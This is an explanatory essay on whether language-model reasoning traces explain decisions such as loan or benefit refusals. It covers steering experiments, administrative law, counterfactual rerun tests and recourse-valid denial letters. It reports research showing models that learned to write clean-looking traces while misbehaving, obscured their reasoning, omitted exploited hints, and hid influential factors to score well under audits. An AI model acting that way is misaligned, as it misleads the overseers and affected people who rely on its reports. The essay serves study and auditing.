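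When the push went the other way, the traces more often grew long and hesitant. One user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a tool that searched for salons by city. Under the push, the model wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the city needed a state after it, and ended with a request for more information. A reviewer who saw only that trace would probably take it for excessive caution.

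Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from activations before the reasoning, but kept pushing the model along it while the model wrote. The flips therefore show that the direction can control the action, not that the model's state before the first word had already settled it. Written reasoning did not prevent the flips, and Qwen3-4B was easier to push with its reasoning switched on. On When2Call, 62 percent of its refusals to call a tool flipped with reasoning and 29 percent without. This may simply be because the push had more chances to affect the decision over a longer text.

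Cox and colleagues found much the same in their five small models. Before the reasoning began, their probes could already predict the final answer accurately, except on logic puzzles, where the models needed the trace most. When the researchers pushed the models towards wrong answers, the models sometimes made up facts in their traces, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other traces, they gave true facts and then a conclusion that didn't follow. But the push changed few answers in a reasoning model, so it may not work on every model that writes long traces.

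The best evidence from a large model comes from Boppana and colleagues, who used a more elaborate probe. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90 percent or higher and never fell below 90 percent. In one of these traces, about the phrase "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about the programming language Python, the model first leaned towards an answer based on an old version of the language, then noticed the difference at step 38 and changed its answer, and the probe's reading changed with it. Reversals and sudden realisations were about twice as common in traces where the probe's confidence was lower. A visible change of mind is therefore some evidence of real reasoning, though Boppana and colleagues couldn't reliably match individual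 reversals to shifts inside the model.

Deciding whether to approve or block an action is like deciding whether to call a tool. Both are choices between two options that a model can often make immediately, so what these experiments found probably applies to checkers too. We can still only guess how often it happens in a large commercial model with a detailed policy in its prompt.

### How training changes what traces disclose

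Any of these results could change, because developers keep training their models. One common method rewards a model when software confirms that its final answer is right. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that this also makes traces more informative early in training. They found that this effect depends on the training data, and that varied data and examples of following instructions were critical. Better reasoning did not in itself make the model more transparent. Where traces did improve, the main causes were less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and the model did not rely more on what it wrote.

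Training can also make traces a worse guide to how a model decided. According to Barez and colleagues, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for bad intentions in its trace learned to write harmless-looking traces while still misbehaving. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that even training on outputs alone can teach a model to obscure its reasoning, and that this behaviour spreads to new tasks. Rewarding short traces is also risky, because a trace can include enough to get the answer right but omit what a reviewer would need. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that taught them to exploit hints for reward, the models' traces mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

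Researchers are now trying to restore disclosure through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* notes that the obvious approach, rewarding a model whenever a monitor can interpret its trace, may produce gains that are small or limited to that monitor. It proposes instead rewarding mutual information, which measures how much a reader can learn about the output from the trace. In principle, a model could score well by stating its verdict early in the trace without naming the fact behind it.

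*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) sets a target closer to what a refused applicant needs, which is that a monitor can tell from the trace that a particular change to the input influenced the response. The paper also discusses a method by Hase and Potts that trains models to predict what they would have answered if the question had been different, and criticises it for covering only multiple-choice questions with two options. That limitation matters less for a checker, which usually chooses between only two verdicts.

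A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Young found that QwQ-32B acknowledged hints 56.3 percent of the time, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a model of the same size, did so 81 percent of the time. When the default model for Claude Code's checker moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, any earlier findings about its traces needed to be tested again. It would also be unwise to train a checker on how convincing its written reasons look, because that rewards convincing reasons whether or not they are true.

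### The dispute over whether traces explain

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The trace doesn't have to describe every internal calculation. In one of their examples, a model gives the right answer but its explanation fails the disclosure condition. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations reported that it added 36 and 59 by combining a remembered approximate sum with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

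They object mainly to how people use reasoning traces. They sorted 1,000 recent papers with a language model's help and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace shows how the model works. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did the same. They accept Zaman and Srivastava's point that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but think any notable amount of it is dangerous in such settings.

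Wang writes about language models that explain people's choices rather than their own, but his standard is still useful here. He distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. For an explanation, he wants evidence that a weaker system would fail to produce. One such weaker system combines a predictor that gets the decision right with a separate component that writes a plausible rationale afterward. If that system would pass a test, then passing the test doesn't show that a model has explained the decision.

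The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, whose senior author is Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model judges, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

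(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the score is 30 percent. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as the explanations shown to users.

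To check something close to whether Wang's narrator would pass this test, Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even against those from stronger models. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference looks real but is small. For GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with another model's, so explanations from models that took no part in the decision provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the explanations' value came from a sensible account of the case that any capable model could have written.

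Some explanations were also much worse than the average. Between 5 and 15 percent were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. Its first explanation was timely and respectable, but it did not follow the same principle in the second case. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average score, 6 percent, against 43 percent for predicting diabetes. When models predicted people's incomes, changing race, sex or age was no more likely than other changes to produce misleading explanations. Most of the misleading explanations there involved changes to education and occupation.

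Mayne and colleagues also make a fair criticism of the hint tests. These tests work only when hints sway the model, which happens less often with newer models, so a model could look better without explaining itself any better. The researchers' own measure keeps working as models improve, but they say it describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

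People who use traces to monitor AI systems need less from them, because a monitor only has to notice a warning sign in time, not know everything that produced an action. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that traces have revealed models cheating on their training tasks. They also acknowledge the argument that complicated misbehaviour takes planning, which a model may be unable to do without writing it down. This supports reading traces for signs of trouble. It gives much less support to clearing a verdict because its trace looks clean, since a quick refusal based on a postcode needs no planning.

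The two camps disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. An auditor with 50,000 verdicts can reasonably use reasoning traces to decide where to start, since the traces are informative on average. But a refused applicant has only one trace, which may be misleading, and she can't tell from the text whether it is. Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether she can rely on it.

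### A timely reason that did not decide the case

The *Chenery* rule and its successors exclude reasons that somebody produces after the decision. A model writes its trace before the verdict, and software can timestamp it, so a trace can pass this test even if it omits what changed the decision. In the tool-call experiment, every trace would have passed, because the model wrote it before acting, nobody edited it afterwards, and it gave a reason for what the model went on to do. But in the flipped cases, the researchers had changed the decision by adding to the model's activations, and a judge with a perfect record of the model's text would have found no sign of this.

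When an official writes down her reasons before signing an order, that is decent evidence that she considered them while the outcome was open. The experiments raise the possibility that a model has all but settled on its verdict by the time it finishes reading the request. If so, reasons that appear before the verdict in its trace can still be after-the-fact reasons. A court would be wrong to treat the trace's time stamp as the time of the decision, because it shows only when the model wrote the text.

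If the trace of a loan refusal mentions the applicant's postcode, the lender has a serious problem and should find out at once whether the postcode made the difference. A reviewer learns little from the postcode's absence, because models often leave out what influenced them. Reviewers should weigh traces as courts weigh people's statements, giving more weight to an admission that hurts the speaker than to a denial that helps. Traces are also good evidence of mistakes that appear in the text, such as a wrong sum or a misread policy, whatever else was going on inside the model.

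### Could traces satisfy American administrative law?

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, judicial law clerk Elliot Ping asks whether agencies could lawfully use AI by prompting a model to write out its steps. Ping starts from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or, in some proceedings, lack substantial evidence. Ping derives three requirements from this that an agency's model must meet reasonably well. Its decisions must fit the evidence and be no more biased than a person's. Its explanations must be detailed enough for a person or another model to replicate the result. The explanations must also have "fidelity to the actual reasoning process the model followed", a requirement Ping bases on *Chenery*.

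Ping concludes that models' reasoning traces aren't ready to be relied on. In the studies Ping describes, some models changed course at the last step or struggled to choose between several valid lines of reasoning. Writing out the steps led models to invent fewer facts, but it also raised their confidence throughout, which made the remaining invented facts harder to detect. Officials who tend to trust machines may accept a plausible explanation without looking further.

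The conclusion is sound, but the three requirements don't hold up equally well against the experiments. An agency can meet the first with ordinary checks, comparing the decision with the file and error rates across groups of applicants. The second is easier to meet than it looks, and meeting it proves less. If another model follows the trace and reaches the same result, the trace supports that result, but the first model may have reached it another way. The steered traces show how readily a model can write reasoning that leads to an action when something else caused it, and Mayne and colleagues found that outsiders' explanations were nearly as useful as a model's own.

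Ping's third requirement goes further than *Chenery*, which doesn't require an agency's stated grounds to match the official's thought process. *Morgan* largely prevents anyone from finding out whether they do. If an agency adopted a model's trace as its own reasons on the day of the decision, a court applying these cases could well accept it as timely and then consider whether the reasons were adequate. A trace might therefore satisfy current law but fail Ping's test. Ping does hedge, writing only that agencies' models would "ideally" describe the steps they took.

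Requiring fidelity of software by law is a good idea, but it would have to be a matter of degree. No trace will disclose everything that affected a verdict, and a court that demanded this would in effect ban the use of language models for these decisions. A court could more sensibly ask the agency for test results showing, for the kind of case in dispute, how often the verdict changes when the trace is cut short and how often traces mention a planted influence that changed the result. The results might be good if the agency's model calculates benefits in several written steps. If the model refuses claims on first reading and writes its reasons afterward, the results would probably be poor, and the agency would need other evidence for the reasons it gave.

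## Testing the reason given for a single verdict

A court can use test results for a whole kind of case to judge how far to trust a model in general. But a refused applicant whose letter gives one reason wants to know whether that reason decided her own case. Anyone who can run the model can test this by changing the fact cited in the letter and running the model again.

### Turning the reason into a prediction

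A reviewer starts by restating the reason as a prediction. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that its model refused the loan because their credit history was only nine months long. If that is right, the model should usually approve the same application with a three-year history. The reviewer changes only the length of the history, runs the model again and compares the verdicts.

The prediction must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check counts only if it could refute the explanation, and that an explanation earns credit for the counterfactual predictions it gets right. A letter that gives the applicant's "overall profile" as the reason makes no specific prediction, so no rerun can count against it. An operator who wants testable reasons has to require the checker to name specific facts.

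Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method on thousands of odd things that models did in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

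For their test set, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having a real effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, which is easy to do by accident in a loan file. For example, giving a 19-year-old a ten-year credit history makes the file impossible, and the model may react to that.

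The researchers also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activations helped another model predict which edits would matter. None did. For now, making the edit and looking at the result is more reliable.

### Why the test needs two controls

If editing the named fact changes the verdict, that doesn't by itself show that the fact mattered, because any edit can change a language model's output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short cases about hiring, lending, insurance and other decisions. When they changed only punctuation or swapped a word for a synonym, about 5 percent of the decisions changed. Changing an analyst's credentials altered 22.6 percent of investment recommendations, far more than those trivial edits did. Changing names and other demographic details altered 2.2 percent of decisions on average, no more than the trivial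 edits did.

The reviewer therefore also needs to test an irrelevant change in the same place. In the loan file, she could keep the nine-month history and change the name of the credit bureau on the same line. If the model approves the loan as often after that edit as it does after she lengthens the history, the length of the history doesn't explain the verdict.

She also needs to enter the same figure elsewhere in the file, because the model might favor the words "36 months" wherever they appear. She can leave the credit history at nine months and enter "36 months" as the length of the applicant's phone contract. If the model also approves that version, it was responding to the figure and not to the fact in the letter. Finally, she needs to rerun the original file unchanged to learn how often the model refuses it.

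### The candidate-rejection study

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used both controls. The models answered factual questions by choosing among four or six candidates, such as films, each with a short profile, then said which rival they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to that rival's profile and asked the question again in a fresh prompt. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, and tried both sentences in the profile of a third candidate that the model had not mentioned.

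Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010. (The sentence came from another film's profile and was untrue of this one, but the stated reason was only that the information was missing.) The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. Adding a sentence about a season of Chilean football instead did not change the choice, nor did adding either sentence to a third film's profile. The stated reason therefore affected the choice, although it was a poor reason, since the question was not about *The Hole in the Wall*.

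The results were much less clear across many questions. For each of two edits, the table counts the cases in which only that edit made the model choose the edited candidate. The odds ratio is the first count divided by the second. Rastogi made twelve such comparisons, so the p-values include a correction for the chance that one would appear significant by luck. The usual cut-off for significance is 0.05.

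| Models and options | Edits compared | Switched only under the first / only under the second | Odds ratio | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B; four options | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the named rival | 25 / 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
| Three other models; four options | The same | 10 / 6 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| The original three models; six options | The same | 32 / 15 | 2.13 | 0.149 |
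| The original three models; six options | Irrelevant sentence, at the named rival or at the third candidate | 36 / 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The odds ratio of 3.57 is evidence that the named fact mattered, and it held up when Rastogi dropped any one of the three models. But it rests on 32 of about 380 cases. In the rest, the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence had the same result. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.54 to 8.26.

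The effect did not replicate in the second set of models. Rastogi notes that the sample was too small to show whether the effect was absent or the test had failed to detect it. All three models in that set belong to or derive from the Qwen family, so they were a narrow test of whether the result generalises.

The clearest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when it was in the profile of the rival the model had named. This was significant only with six options, but it is plausible because the rival a model names is usually its second choice, so a small change may be enough to make the model switch. Without the irrelevant-sentence control, a reviewer could easily mistake this effect, which is unrelated to the stated reason, for proof that the reason was true.

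A programming error nearly changed the conclusions. Rastogi used a text-matching rule to identify the candidate each answer chose. In 17.1 percent of the answers that could be checked, the rule returned a candidate that the model had just rejected. In the film example, one answer began with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the rule recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. With the faulty rule, six of the twelve comparisons would have passed the significance test instead of four. Anyone who runs this test should have the checker return its verdict in a fixed field, and should read a sample of the answers.

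Two other findings limit what the study can prove. First, the added facts and the irrelevant sentences often differed in how naturally they read in context. In the third of cases where they were closest in fluency, the main effect fell to an odds ratio of 2.00 and was no longer significant. Second, about 32 percent of the models' specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact they called missing. A reviewer can catch this mistake by comparing the reason with the file before rerunning anything.

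### Reasons for a preference that a label caused

A reviewer can also keep every relevant fact the same and change something that should not matter. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) did this with five small AI judges, language models that compared pairs of summaries and explained each choice. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

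The judges saw the same summaries with no labels, with labels showing whether a language model or an older program had written each one, with those labels swapped, or with badges that carried no information. Since only the labels differed, they must have caused any systematic change in the verdicts.

Without labels, Mistral-7B preferred summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 pairs. It preferred summary 1 in all 1,000 with the original labels, with the swapped labels and with the empty badges. For Gemma-2-9B, the corresponding counts were 540, 1,000, 800 and 960. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this as judges following the labels, but their counts don't quite fit that. If the judges had followed the labels' content, swapping the labels should have reversed the preference, but all five judges still leaned towards summary 1. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their content. Either way,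 each judge wrote a few sentences on why one summary was better, although the labelling was the real cause of its choice.

The explanations also changed when the verdict did not. Tapwal and colleagues report a difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too high to take literally because unrelated texts would score about 0.5. A simpler and more useful measure is how many explanations echoed the label even though it had not changed the verdict. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, between a quarter and nearly half did.

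When the researchers showed the judges swapped labels and then revealed the original ones, the judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts. Telling them to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made little difference. The judges changed between 5 and 22 percent of their verdicts under a stricter procedure, in which the judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, the software locked the notes, and the judge then scored the summaries from the notes alone.

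Part of that improvement came from calling ties. The ordinary judges never declared one, although their instructions allowed it, while the judges with locked notes called 82 to 94 percent of the unlabelled pairs ties, which is the right answer for near-identical summaries. A checker that has to approve or block an action has no such option unless its operator lets it send doubtful cases to a person. The study also covers only small models and gives no confidence intervals. Even so, locking the findings before the verdict takes little extra work and gives a reviewer fixed findings to test.

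### When more than one fact is enough

Removing one ground for a refusal doesn't change the verdict if another ground is enough by itself. If a short credit history and a temporary contract were each enough, a reviewer who removed only one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Watching a system more closely doesn't always show which part explains its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny system in which two parts each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Each part alone accounts for everything the system does, so nothing in its ordinary behaviour can single out one of them as the explanation.

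When each rule can bar a request by itself, a denial often has more than one sufficient reason. In Arunkumar V's model of the US food assistance rules, this was true of 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that led to a denial. The share may differ among real applicants, but a reviewer of such a system should expect the problem.

She can solve it by first removing the other possible grounds. She makes the job permanent and the debts low, then compares a nine-month history with a three-year one. If the model refuses only the nine-month version, the short history was enough for a refusal by itself. Testing every combination soon takes many tests, because five facts with two values each give 32 versions of the file, and ten give 1,024. She can keep the number manageable by testing only the grounds listed in the policy, but she will then miss a forbidden ground, such as a postcode, unless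 she adds it too.

### How many reruns are enough

In Rastogi's study, which ran the models with randomness switched off, all 1,264 unchanged reruns reproduced the original choice. Commercial services are less consistent. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge 500 pairs of answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. An identical rerun gave a different outcome on 21.2 percent of the prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes nearly cancelled out. An operator that monitors only its total approval rate would not notice such changes.

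How often a verdict changes when the same case is rerun depends on the model and the case. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. Verdicts may be more stable when a model sorts things into categories than when it compares two good answers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same answer every time for 91.1 percent of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that about 3 percent of one system's yes-or-no verdicts changed at least once in five passes, all on cases that the system rated close to 50 percent. Approving or blocking an action is more like these last two tasks. But people contest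 borderline verdicts more than obvious ones, so the verdicts that reach a reviewer are probably less stable than average.

Suppose the lender's model refuses the original loan file 90 percent of the time. The reviewer changes the credit history to three years, runs the model once and gets an approval. This is weak evidence that the change caused the approval, because the model approves the unchanged file in one run out of ten.

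Next, she runs the edited file and the irrelevant-change control five times each. The model refuses the control four times and the edited file twice. If the edit did nothing, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time, so she runs all four versions 20 times each.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Credit history changed from nine months to 36 | 7 |
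| Credit history left at nine months, name of the credit bureau changed | 17 |
| Credit history left at nine months, "36 months" entered for the phone contract | 17 |

Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 17 and 7 about three times in a thousand. The credit history clearly matters, but it isn't the only factor, because the model still refuses about a third of the time without it.

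She could have estimated the number of runs in advance. Statisticians call this power analysis, which *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes as finding the smallest sample that will detect an effect of a given size with a chosen probability, typically 80 percent. If *p* and *q* are the refusal rates for the two versions, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

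The 7.85 allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With a starting refusal rate of 90 percent, it gives these figures:

| Refusal rate after the edit | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 40% | 11 |
| 70% | 59 |
| 80% | 197 |

The formula somewhat underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, so 20 runs is safer than 11. Large effects take few runs to confirm, while a fact that shifts the refusal rate by ten points takes hundreds. Even a large number of runs provides no evidence about other applicants because, as *The Dice Roll Method* points out, repeated questions to one model are not independent samples from a population. The reviewer should also alternate between the versions, so that a change in the provider's service affects all of them equally.

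Checking the original verdict takes fewer runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two AI judges each question 50 times and found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority from all 50 with 95 percent probability on average. The most unstable questions needed 15 runs to reach that probability. If the AI refuses the unchanged loan file in 11 of 20 runs, facts in the file may explain why the case was close, but none of them explains why the applicant was refused that day rather than approved.

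### What a failed test lets a reviewer conclude

Suppose instead that refusals had stayed at 17 in 20 with the longer credit history, and that the reviewer had got the same result after removing the other grounds for refusal. She could conclude that the history made no large difference to this model's verdict on this file. The letter would then have given the applicant a reason that was not operative, and the lender should have to find the operative one. If she had not removed the other grounds, she could say only that the test did not support the reason.

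She could not conclude that the refusal was wrong, because the applicant might still not qualify under the lender's policy. The failed test is also not evidence of deceit, since a model can give a false explanation without anything like an intention to mislead. Showing that the postcode caused the refusal would need a separate test.

Passing the test can't strictly prove what caused the original decision because, as Rastogi notes, a rerun is a second decision. That doubt is small enough for most purposes if the rerun uses the same model and the saved inputs, and the refusal recurs in nearly every unchanged run. More seriously, the stated reason may be true but leave out something more important. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest measured effect on Claude's answers to a medical exam question, at 0.32 against 0.10 for the next factor. Claude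 never mentioned it in its explanations, so a reviewer who tested only the stated reasons would have missed it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that testing only the stated reasons can also encourage a model to leave some out. They measure a fact's influence, *D*, as the share of replacement values that change the answer. An estimate from *n* replacements has a variance of *D*(1 − *D*)/*n*, so with three replacements and a true influence of one half, the typical error is 29 percentage points. If auditors mostly check the facts that a model calls important, and penalise it when its report differs from these noisy estimates, the model scores better by naming fewer facts. When Zhang and colleagues told five commercial models how they would be scored, the models almost always switched between hiding influences and reporting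 them, depending on the audit rule. Models that are not rewarded in this way may not behave like that, but auditors can easily guard against the problem by reserving a fixed share of the tests for facts that the model did not name.

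## Writing a denial that the affected person can act on

A family in the United States applies for public housing. Its income is low enough, but its net assets are over the limit and it owns a home that it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough to bar the family. Arunkumar V gave the rules and this application to the language model Gemma-4-12B and asked it to explain the refusal. The model correctly answered that the family's assets exceeded the $100,000 limit and cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will have to refuse it again because of the home.

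The explanation contains no mistakes, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem. The family needs recourse, and an operator can work out in advance whether an explanation offers any.

### When one true reason is enough

A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever else the application contains, where every fact in the set is needed for that guarantee. This family's refusal has two sufficient reasons, the size of its assets and its ownership of the home. An explanation has recourse validity if changing the facts it cites, and nothing else, could turn the denial into an approval. The request itself must stay the same. A student who wants a Pell grant, a federal grant for undergraduates, gets no recourse from an explanation that could only help her get a different kind of aid.

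In symbols, let *D* be the decision rule and *x* the application, so that *D*(*x*) = deny. Let Δ be the set of facts that the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if

*D*(*y*) = allow for at least one application *y* that matches *x* on every fact outside Δ.

Call the sufficient reasons *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *Rₙ*, again leaving out facts that define the request. The explanation is then recourse-valid exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every *R*. (If the request alone guarantees a refusal, no explanation can help and the measure does not apply.)

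Suppose the family's income is also too high. The US regulation *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* (eCFR) exempts a family from the bar on homeowners if it is offering the home for sale. If we ignore the other exceptions, the family has three sufficient reasons for denial: {income}, {assets} and {owns a home, not for sale}.

| Facts in the explanation | Reasons it leaves untouched | Can changing those facts lead to admission? |
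|---|---|---|
| Assets | Income; home | No |
| Income and assets | Home | No |
| Owns a home, not for sale | Income; assets | No |
| Income, assets, not for sale | None | Yes |

Changing the income and assets cited in the explanation would not help the family, because it would still own a home that is not for sale, and those two facts guarantee a refusal. The same is true of any explanation that cites none of the facts in one of the reasons for refusal, because acting on the explanation leaves those facts unchanged.

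Conversely, if an explanation includes a fact from every sufficient reason, some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal. If no such change existed, the uncited facts would guarantee the refusal by themselves. Removing the unnecessary ones would leave a sufficient reason that contains no cited fact, which contradicts the assumption. In the last row of the table, the family would have to reduce its income and assets and put the home up for sale.

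Arunkumar V presents this as a restatement of a known result in logic. It is useful because an operator can tell from the rules alone, before a model has written anything, when a single true reason won't be enough. In six of the seven rule systems studied, no single reason was enough in 95 to 100 percent of the denials that had two or more reasons. The exception was a set of example rules for GitHub, a code-sharing site. In those rules, the user's role was part of every reason, so changing the role could resolve them all.

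### What 20 models wrote

The seven systems were two sets of example policies for the rule engine Cedar, two for Gatekeeper, and simplified versions of the US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Arunkumar V drew 60 denials from each, half with one reason and half with several, and had 20 language models explain them. The models ranged from small ones with public weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They answered each prompt five times and produced 141,750 explanations in all.

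Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and software then checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the decision. A person labelled 200 explanations by hand and got the same result for 95 percent of them.

When a denial had several reasons, the five leading commercial models gave recourse 92 to 99 percent of the time, while the 11 smallest models did so 23 to 70 percent of the time. Rates fell for every group as the number of reasons grew.

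| Independent reasons | Small models | Small models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a denial had several reasons, four open models gave recourse 40 to 77 percent of the time if they answered directly or with little reasoning, and 89 to 99 percent of the time if they reasoned at length first. For denials with four or more reasons, the smallest change that would reverse the decision altered 4.5 facts on average, and even strong models tended to leave something out. More reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate on these denials from 76 to 93 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 76 to 78 percent. The bottom row of the table covers only 34 denials, so its figures are less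 certain than the rest.

#### Asking whether the reason is correct

Arunkumar V used a measure called AUROC to compare ways of catching bad explanations. It is the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A check that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

One check tested whether the explanation included a reason that the rule system had recorded for the denial. It scored 0.93 for the small models on denials with a single reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models on denials with several, which is no better than guessing. The proof predicts this drop because one true reason is enough for recourse when the denial has only one, but seldom when it has several. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent would have left the person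 with another refusal.

AI judges did little better when they rated whether the reasons were correct. Three judges gave 84 to 89 percent of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their AUROCs were between 0.56 and 0.62. In the same prompt, they also rated whether the person would succeed by changing exactly the facts in the explanation. The AUROCs for those ratings were 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

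So an operator can use an AI judge to screen denial letters if it asks the judge whether the changes a letter suggests would alter the outcome, but it first has to test the judge on cases with known answers. An operator with a fixed set of rules doesn't need a judge. It can enter the suggested changes, rerun the rules and hold back the letter if the result is still a denial. If a language model makes the decision, the operator can try the same check using the repeated runs described in the previous section, though the result will be a probability.

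### What improved the explanations

The easiest remedy was to add one sentence to the prompt telling the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the denial. This raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent, by between 14 and 61 points. Gemma-3-12B, the worst of the 20 models, went from 23 to 84 percent. The commercial models had little room to improve and gained at most five points. The small models' explanations became longer, and most of the models also cited more facts unrelated to the denial.

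Asking the models for advice did not help. When Arunkumar V told three of the small models to say exactly what the person would need to change, recourse validity changed by −6 to +2 points. The models apparently still picked one reason and gave advice about that. Addressing the explanation to the applicant instead of the audit log did help, mostly because the models could then write more than four sentences.

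The models did best when they were given the reasons. Software can compute every sufficient reason from the decision rules and put the list in the prompt, so that the model only has to word it. With this list, the same three models averaged 95 percent, up from 23 to 40 percent unaided. When Gemma-4-31B had to explain decisions without seeing the rules, its score fell from 97 to 58 percent overall and from 100 to 15 percent on public housing. An agency that buys a writing tool and gives it only the application and the verdict should expect similarly poor letters.

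### Advice that fails, and facts nobody can change

Recourse validity is an upper bound on how often an explanation helps. It requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the denial, even if that change isn't specified. An explanation that cites every fact in the file could pass but would be useless to the applicant.

Arunkumar V therefore also tested the advice by applying the exact changes that the explanations proposed. When three small models had to say what the person should change, 25 to 34 percent of their explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice led to approval only 17 to 21 percent of the time. Thirteen models, including two commercial ones, also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. Their recourse validity ranged from 37 to 95 percent, but their advice worked in 8 to 56 percent of cases. An operator that reports only recourse validity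 will make its letters seem much more useful than they are.

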